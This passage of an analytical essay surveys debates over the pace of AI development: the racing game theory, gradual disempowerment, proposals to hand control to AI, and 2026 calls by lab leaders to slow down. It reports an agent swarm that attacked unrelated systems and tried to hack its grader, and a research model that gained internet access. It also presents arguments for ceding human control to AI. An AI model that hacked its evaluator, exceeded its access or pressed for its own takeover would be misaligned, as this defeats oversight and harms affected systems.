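The essay therefore proposes slowing the intelligence explosion, which would delay many decisive moments at once. It acknowledges that this would be difficult, because each country would be tempted to speed up in secret and overtake the others, and governments would struggle to police improvements in software. But political leaders have a lot to lose from extreme growth. An economy that doubled every six months would be about a thousand times as large after five years, and those in power at the start might not stay in power. Spying would also make it hard to cheat for long, so each country could slow down on the condition that others did too.

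Forethought's essay suggests several ways to slow down:

- A country with a large lead could pause at critical moments without falling behind. It could keep people involved in AI research, and avoid combining its companies' chips, which would roughly triple the compute available for the largest training runs.
- Rivals could let one country go ahead in return for enforceable promises to share power and wealth. A guaranteed 80 percent of an enormous prize is better than an 80 percent chance of all of it, because the last fifth matters much less to the winner than the first.
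- Several countries could build the technology together.
- Governments could require safety tests for any AI that helps to develop AI, or limit how many chips and power stations companies build each year.

The first three could also concentrate power, because they put one country or project in front. The essay favors versions that divide power among several companies, an alliance of democracies or the whole world. Relying on a large lead could also make the race faster without bringing the promised slowdown, because a country that doesn't already have a large lead must speed up to get one, and its rivals may respond by speeding up too.

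Governments could also make fewer choices permanent. Forethought's essay recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, an international satellite network, began with interim agreements. They opened negotiations on permanent agreements after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. Because the first terms were temporary, countries other than the United States were more willing to join. Expiry dates would leave room for moral progress even if AI advanced quickly, but only if those in power obeyed them.

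### Slow change that ends badly

A gradual transition could also fix bad outcomes in place. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might lose control of the future without any sudden jump in AI capabilities or any plot by AI systems. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need human work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60 percent of the economy for over a century. If AI replaced that labour, workers would lose their income and the power to strike. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

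These losses could reinforce each other. Companies that profited from replacing people could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more people. A company or country that refused to take part would lose to competitors that took part. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping this, and that making each AI system obey its designers wouldn't be enough.

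Rising incomes could hide the fact that people's share of the economy is shrinking. Suppose people's total income grows by 3 percent a year while the economy grows by 10 percent. After 30 years, their income is 2.4 times as high, but their share of the economy has fallen by 86 percent. Because their total income never falls, there may never be a moment when most people think they need to act.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out resistance. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every feedback makes the problem worse, whereas real societies contain unions, political movements and people who refuse to use a technology. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and a belief that AI will soon take over could cause sudden political conflict long before any AI was capable of taking over. If so,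 slow technical progress wouldn't guarantee slow social change.

Jedlička shows that gradual decline isn't inevitable, but people need leverage to resist it, and their leverage shrinks along with their share of the work. Slower change would help if people used the early years to secure rights and income that didn't depend on their labour. If they didn't, a 50-year transition could have the same outcome as a five-year one.

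### Whether human values are the right ones

Most arguments for delay assume that humans should stay in control. Barnett challenges this assumption because he thinks an AI civilisation could be as valuable as a human one. He compares an AI takeover to each generation dying and leaving the world to the next, and thinks critics have offered little evidence about whether AI values would be better or worse than ours. One critic replied that this uncertainty is no reason to treat the two civilisations as equal. Another replied that our own values are our only guide to what is good.

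If we know nothing about AI values, there may be a good reason to wait and learn more. Suppose a human future is worth 1, and an AI future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. Handing over control blindly is worth 1 on average, the same as keeping it. If people could first learn which kind of AI they had, they would hand over control only to the better kind, and the average would rise to 1.5. So Barnett's symmetry makes pace irrelevant only if nobody can learn anything useful about AI values before the decision becomes permanent.

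Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post in Forethought's newsletter, that people should eventually give AI most high-stakes decisions. AI systems could become wiser and kinder than any human leader, and could decide quickly enough to manage a rapidly changing world. They should be willing to change their values in response to good arguments, because otherwise they might preserve the moral errors of the twenty-first century. If there are no moral facts, they could act like a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to the support it would have after careful thought.

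The essay is mainly about whether to hand over control, and less about when, but it sets demanding conditions. People would need strong evidence that the AI systems weren't hiding their real motives. The systems would also need stable preferences, great skill in philosophy and a record of good decisions on less important matters, such as running a company. These conditions favour a careful handover. But Bentham's Bulldog worries that rules to prevent a handover in the near future would make it less likely ever to happen.

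The case for accepting a risky handover depends on a guess that a future under human control would be worth less than a tenth of one guided by a compromise between moral views. If a failed handover is worth nothing, a 10 percent chance of success is then enough to justify it. If the human future were worth half as much as the compromise, the handover would need a 50 percent chance. Even someone who accepts the lower threshold has a strong reason to wait for more testing, which would double the expected worth of the attempt if it raised the chance of success from 20 to 40 percent.

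The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. But if Dai is right that people are easily misled by plausible arguments, a persuasive system could pass that test without being wise.

### Which conditions favour speed

The table shows when the transition starts separately from how fast it goes, because the same condition can favour both an early start and a slow transition.

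| If this is true | Better values are more likely with | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Values improve faster than dangers build up | a later start | Past trends may not continue |
| Values drift or decay | an earlier start | Surveys can't show which values are right |
| People can compare several paths and choose | a slower transition | Competition may choose for them |
| Today's leading powers are unusually decent | an earlier start | They may change once they have AI |
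| Haste lets a small group take control | a slower transition | Some ways of slowing down also concentrate power |
| Extremists might seize AI during a long wait | an earlier start | Nobody knows how likely this is |
| People lose their leverage as AI replaces their work | a slower transition, if they use the time to secure rights | They may not notice in time |
| AI values are as likely to be better as worse | a later start if people can learn which, otherwise no difference | AI systems may hide their values |
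| Reflective AI would decide better than people | an earlier start and a slow handover | People may be poor judges of wisdom |

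## How have arguments about pace shaped what companies and governments do?

AI companies and governments have had to choose a pace without knowing which of these conditions hold. In 2023 they argued mainly about when AGI should arrive and whether to pause. By 2025 American politicians were arguing about which country should have AGI first, and in 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories asked for a slowdown.

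### An early start or a pause

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published "Planning for AGI and Beyond". He wrote that AGI could come soon or late, and that progress from there to much more powerful systems could be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought an early arrival followed by slow progress would be the safest combination. They expected developers to coordinate more easily if AGI came early, and society to have time to adapt if later progress was slow. They also thought an early arrival would make later progress slower, because less unused hardware would have built up by then.

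The hardware argument works if the supply of chips grows at the same rate whatever AI companies do. At the recent rate of about 3.3-fold a year, developers who reached AGI five years later would have nearly 400 times as much computing power to improve it further. But AI companies buy many of those chips, and they buy more when they expect AGI soon. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres within four years. Spending like this brings AGI closer and also supplies the hardware for rapid progress afterwards.

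Altman added that leading developers might at some point need to limit how quickly they increased the compute used for new models. The Future of Life Institute quoted this remark in its open letter the following month and replied that that point had come. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted laboratories to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause.

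In March 2023, the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It warned that capabilities were growing faster than anyone could understand or control them. It also raised questions about direction, such as whether to automate all jobs, and said that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Most of the debate that followed was about the proposed pause. No leading laboratory agreed to it, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company that July.

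### Why racing can look like the best choice

People who oppose slowing down often argue that a rival would overtake anyone who did. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this reasoning as a game between two countries. In each cell, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
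| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both countries race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The argument values losing at 0 because it assumes that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Supporters of racing also want AGI's benefits soon, and they point out that safety researchers learn most from the latest systems, so slowing AI down might slow safety research too.

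Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI is more harmful, and may bring less benefit, than its supporters believe. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to study each generation before a better one replaces it. Much of this research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if a country feels unable to stop when a system fails one. Even a perfectly obedient AGI could cause a war, because a rival country that expected to lose its independence might attack first. AI that could locate nuclear submarines would also weaken deterrence.

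A country that is one generation of AI ahead might not gain enough power to dominate any other. It might need to be 15 generations ahead, and a rival could prevent such a lead by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres.

They therefore lower each country's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. The case for racing still holds, since 1 is more than 0. But the change matters if A's choice influences B's, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would. Suppose B would certainly race if A did. With the original payoffs, A should hold back only if the chance that B would race anyway is below one in three. With the lower payoff, that threshold rises to two in three. These thresholds are only illustrative, because the two philosophers intend the order of the payoffs to matter, not their exact size.

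A more pessimistic view of the risks would change the payoffs. If a race between both countries were worth −1, A would do better to hold back even if it knew that B would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, but they are unsure what a country should do against an opponent that is certain to race.

The danger of a race also depends on how much the competitors mind losing. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams that can go faster by neglecting safety. A team's progress is its capability minus its safety effort. The effort ranges from 0 to 1 and is also the probability that the team's AI turns out safe. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can win while keeping the risk of disaster down to:

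1 − Δ/e

Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, and e measures how much the others mind losing. It is 1 if a rival's safe AI is worth nothing to them and close to 0 if it is almost as good as their own. The formula applies when Δ is smaller than e. With an advantage of 0.3 and an e of 1, the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If the losers would still get half the benefits, e is 0.5 and the risk falls to 40 percent, because they have less reason to neglect safety to overtake the leader.

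### Winning as the measure of success

The US government openly embraced the race in 2025. At an international AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Vance also had views about direction. He wanted AI to be free of ideological bias, good for workers and not used for authoritarian censorship, but he presented American leadership as the way to achieve these goals.

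In July the White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the plan's statement that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

Speed in a race is relative to the other competitors. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China and both countries start developing AI twice as fast. The United States still wins, but its lead shrinks to six months and everyone has half as long to prepare. If China's progress slows because it can't buy advanced chips, the American lead grows without any American laboratory going faster. The Action Plan included measures to speed up American development, through lighter regulation and faster construction of data centres, and to slow China's, through stricter enforcement of export controls.

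Winning would settle who controlled the first AGI, which is one part of the direction of change. It wouldn't ensure that the system obeyed its developers, that the government remained accountable to voters, or that ordinary people shared the benefits. The Action Plan recommended research on understanding and controlling AI, but it didn't make the pace of development depend on the results.

AI companies shared some of these assumptions. In its statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic began its recommendations with the need for democracies to lead in AI. It also said that people must "accelerate our actions to match accelerating AI progress". Anthropic was worried that AI was moving too fast for institutions, and at that time it proposed to speed up the institutions.

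### From faster laws to slower AI

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was still making a similar complaint in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He notes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but by 2026 were writing most of the leading companies' software.

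In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that industry and governments might need the option to buy time, but that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but left open whether anyone should use those tools yet.

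That September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked for the slowdown itself. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. The economic damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

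He also thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

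In the terms of Binder's model, Amodei believes that waiting a year now makes a launch much safer than waiting a year in 2023 would have. That belief is plausible, but by itself it could always justify postponing a slowdown, since researchers will learn even more from next year's models. His argument therefore also depends on his fear of the swarm, which gives a reason not to wait for those models. Gan's model supports acting fairly early, since a pause in it does the most good before the climb in capability and does harm near the end. Amodei's argument also concerns only technical safety research. The 2023 signatories wanted time for rules and institutions as well, and a legislature could have started on those before the models were worth studying.

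People have used "pacing" to mean different things. For Amodei it means a balanced rate of progress that leaves companies time to make each model safe. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed. A company could satisfy the second meaning by stopping for a year and then progressing faster than before, as in the example based on Gan's model.

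### Three steps and a limited lead

Amodei proposed to slow AI development in three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
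3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking whether they comply.

Amodei combined this with an effort to hold China back. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted it to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres.

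The American lead limits how much the first two steps can achieve alone. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American companies slowed down until that lead was gone, they would gain at most a year, which is the lower end of what he hoped for. Gaining more time would require a deal with China or export controls that slowed Chinese laboratories.

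Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, thinks even two years would be far too short. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. If the negotiations failed and China raced ahead, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

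### Washington, Beijing and the courts

Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had agreed with Amodei by the evening of the day he published his essay. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to all of these companies, so a slowdown could cost it a great deal.

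President Trump rejected the idea. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). He also said the country could have guardrails, but his slogan defines success as winning and doesn't address whether a slower victory would be better than a faster one.

Reactions in China focused on the same race. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). A few days later, Global Times quoted Chinese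 experts who saw no real conflict between the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who didn't. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that these experts believed both camps wanted to contain China.

The Chinese newspaper has an obvious interest in making this complaint, but the plan does have the weakness it describes. In the racing game, each country gets a payoff of 3 when both hold back. If China also had to accept a permanent shortage of chips, holding back would mean agreeing to stay behind, and its payoff might be closer to what it would get by losing.

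Chinese officials have shown some concern about the risks. Castillo and Chan mention that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help both countries respond to an accident, though it doesn't limit how fast either develops AI.

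Coordination between the companies drew a legal challenge within a week. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, claiming that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Competition law usually treats an agreement to produce less as harmful to customers, because they pay more or wait longer. For most products, faster improvement is better for the buyer. But if AI research also endangers people who aren't customers, judging a slowdown by its effect on customers leaves out much of the harm.

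The subscribers' suspicion isn't absurd, however. In Gan's model, laboratories that follow a common rule in their joint interest move several times slower than laboratories that race. That pace might be slower or faster than the one that suits everyone else, which is a reason for a government, rather than the companies, to set the limit.

### A case for pacing from the other side

Some people who want AI to advance quickly have also supported pacing. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up the idea in a subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The phrase adapts a military saying that soldiers who move carefully arrive sooner because they make fewer mistakes.

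The saying would hold for AI if safety work prevented more delay, on average, than it caused. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an accident so serious that governments ban further development for five years. If a two-month delay for safety work halves that chance, it saves six months on average and so brings advanced AI forward by four months. If the initial chance is only 2 percent, the same delay saves about 18 days on average and isn't worthwhile for someone who cares only about speed.

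This reasoning could help people who disagree about the long-term future support the same safety measures. But it justifies caution only as a way of going faster overall. For example, it gives no reason to slow down to distribute power more widely if faster development would concentrate power without causing accidents.

### A six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in late November, Amodei (2026) explicitly separates speed from direction. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, but thinks developers must now both steer in the right direction and "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

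He proposes a law based on five principles. The first three require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. The fourth limits the speed of recursive self-improvement by making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The fifth is pacing frontier development itself. The government could also block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

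Anthropic adopted a weaker version of the speed limit as an experiment, with a 14-day wait. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

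Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's model gave a very different impression. Lifland reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The waiting periods would have larger effects if companies kept to them throughout the climb:

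| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All the figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

The six weeks and the two or three days measure different things. Amodei compares Anthropic with its competitors, and six weeks could be a large part of one company's lead over another. Lifland's model estimates when dangerous AI will arrive, and Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The company can therefore make a real commercial sacrifice without changing that date much. If every company took the same pause, none would lose ground to another, so a rule for the whole industry could delay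 dangerous AI for longer with less commercial harm to each company.

The delay may also do more good than its length suggests, since Anthropic meant to use it to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the relevant passage of the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter there pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Shifting staff could improve safety even without delaying the next model. But nobody outside the company can yet say how much safer the six weeks will make the model.

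OpenAI also paused some of its work twice in 2026. According to Axios, in August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it now trains them without live internet access. An eleven-day pause hardly affects the date of AGI, but it showed that a leading laboratory could stop when something went wrong and change its methods before continuing.

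Competition can still weaken voluntary promises. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling superintelligent AI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company never provided the fifth of its compute it had promised for this work. At Anthropic, Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good safety practices to attract staff and customers. He accepts that Anthropic has more influence if it leads, but that leading also accelerates the whole field.

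The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that this makes competitors race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's current safety standards badly inadequate, so copying them wouldn't justify the extra speed. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set a good example from second place. The disagreement is partly about facts, because it depends on how much safety practices spread and how much one company's progress speeds up the others. Amodei offers his experience of recruitment as evidence that practices spread, but neither writer measures the effect on speed.

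### What pace do people want?

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This figure includes both people who want somewhat slower progress and people who want it to stop.

Hendrix found five national polls of Americans from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 percent said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, which may explain part of the range. In one of the more detailed polls, conducted in late September by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent said that AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing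 too fast*). Another September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, and that they were hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

A question about whether AI is moving "too fast" combines speed with benefit, because "too fast" implies that slower would be better. People can answer yes for incompatible reasons. One person may fear that new models will escape human control, another may want time to retrain for a different job, and a third may dislike AI at any speed. The question also doesn't specify whether research, product releases or employers' use of AI would slow down. It leaves out the possible downsides of a delay, such as later medical treatments, so the answers can't show how long a delay people would accept.

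In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans agreed much more about some goals for AI than about its pace. Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely than Republicans to call the pace too fast, but similar shares of each party wanted the government to give high priority to human control of AI, American workers and innovation. They disagreed more about the environment and about competition with other countries.

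*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), an earlier survey of 111 AI professionals, asked a clearer question about timing. Most of the AI safety researchers wanted people to build AGI "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and the survey found little agreement within or between professions. About two-thirds of the participants were academics and fewer than one in ten were safety researchers, so the safety and industry groups were too small to show what either profession thinks as a whole.

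### Who decides and who benefits?

By the end of 2026, the argument about pace had changed what leading companies were willing to say and, to a smaller extent, what they did. In 2023, calls for a slowdown came mainly from outside the leading laboratories. Three years later, their own leaders were calling for one. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators, and six companies had signed the White House accord. But the accord didn't limit the pace of AI development, and Congress hadn't passed the law that Amodei wanted.

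The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks the debate gave too little attention to who would set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere, but objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and depend on the industry regulating itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the law requires them and the government can impose heavy fines.

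He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the engineers working beside them, many would eventually apply to join the company. If the industry's backers matched the engineers' salaries, the evaluators would be less independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, an energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

In his second essay, Amodei partly answers Karpf's worry about who writes the rules. He wants evaluators to have a legal right of access and the government to be able to block dangerous models. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm. Karpf's worry would still apply if Congress copied the rules from the companies. Voters may share that worry. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 percent approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39 percent trusted neither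 party to do a good job.

A slower pace would give the public more time to take part in these decisions, as Amodei hopes, but not a vote or a share of the profits. If the same few companies ended up owning the most capable AI whether it took two years or five to develop, the extra years might make it safer without changing who benefited. Sharing the benefits could also make AI safer. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, guaranteeing the losers half of the winner's benefits reduces the risk of disaster as much as doubling the leader's advantage. None of Amodei's five principles deals with how companies or countries would share their gains.
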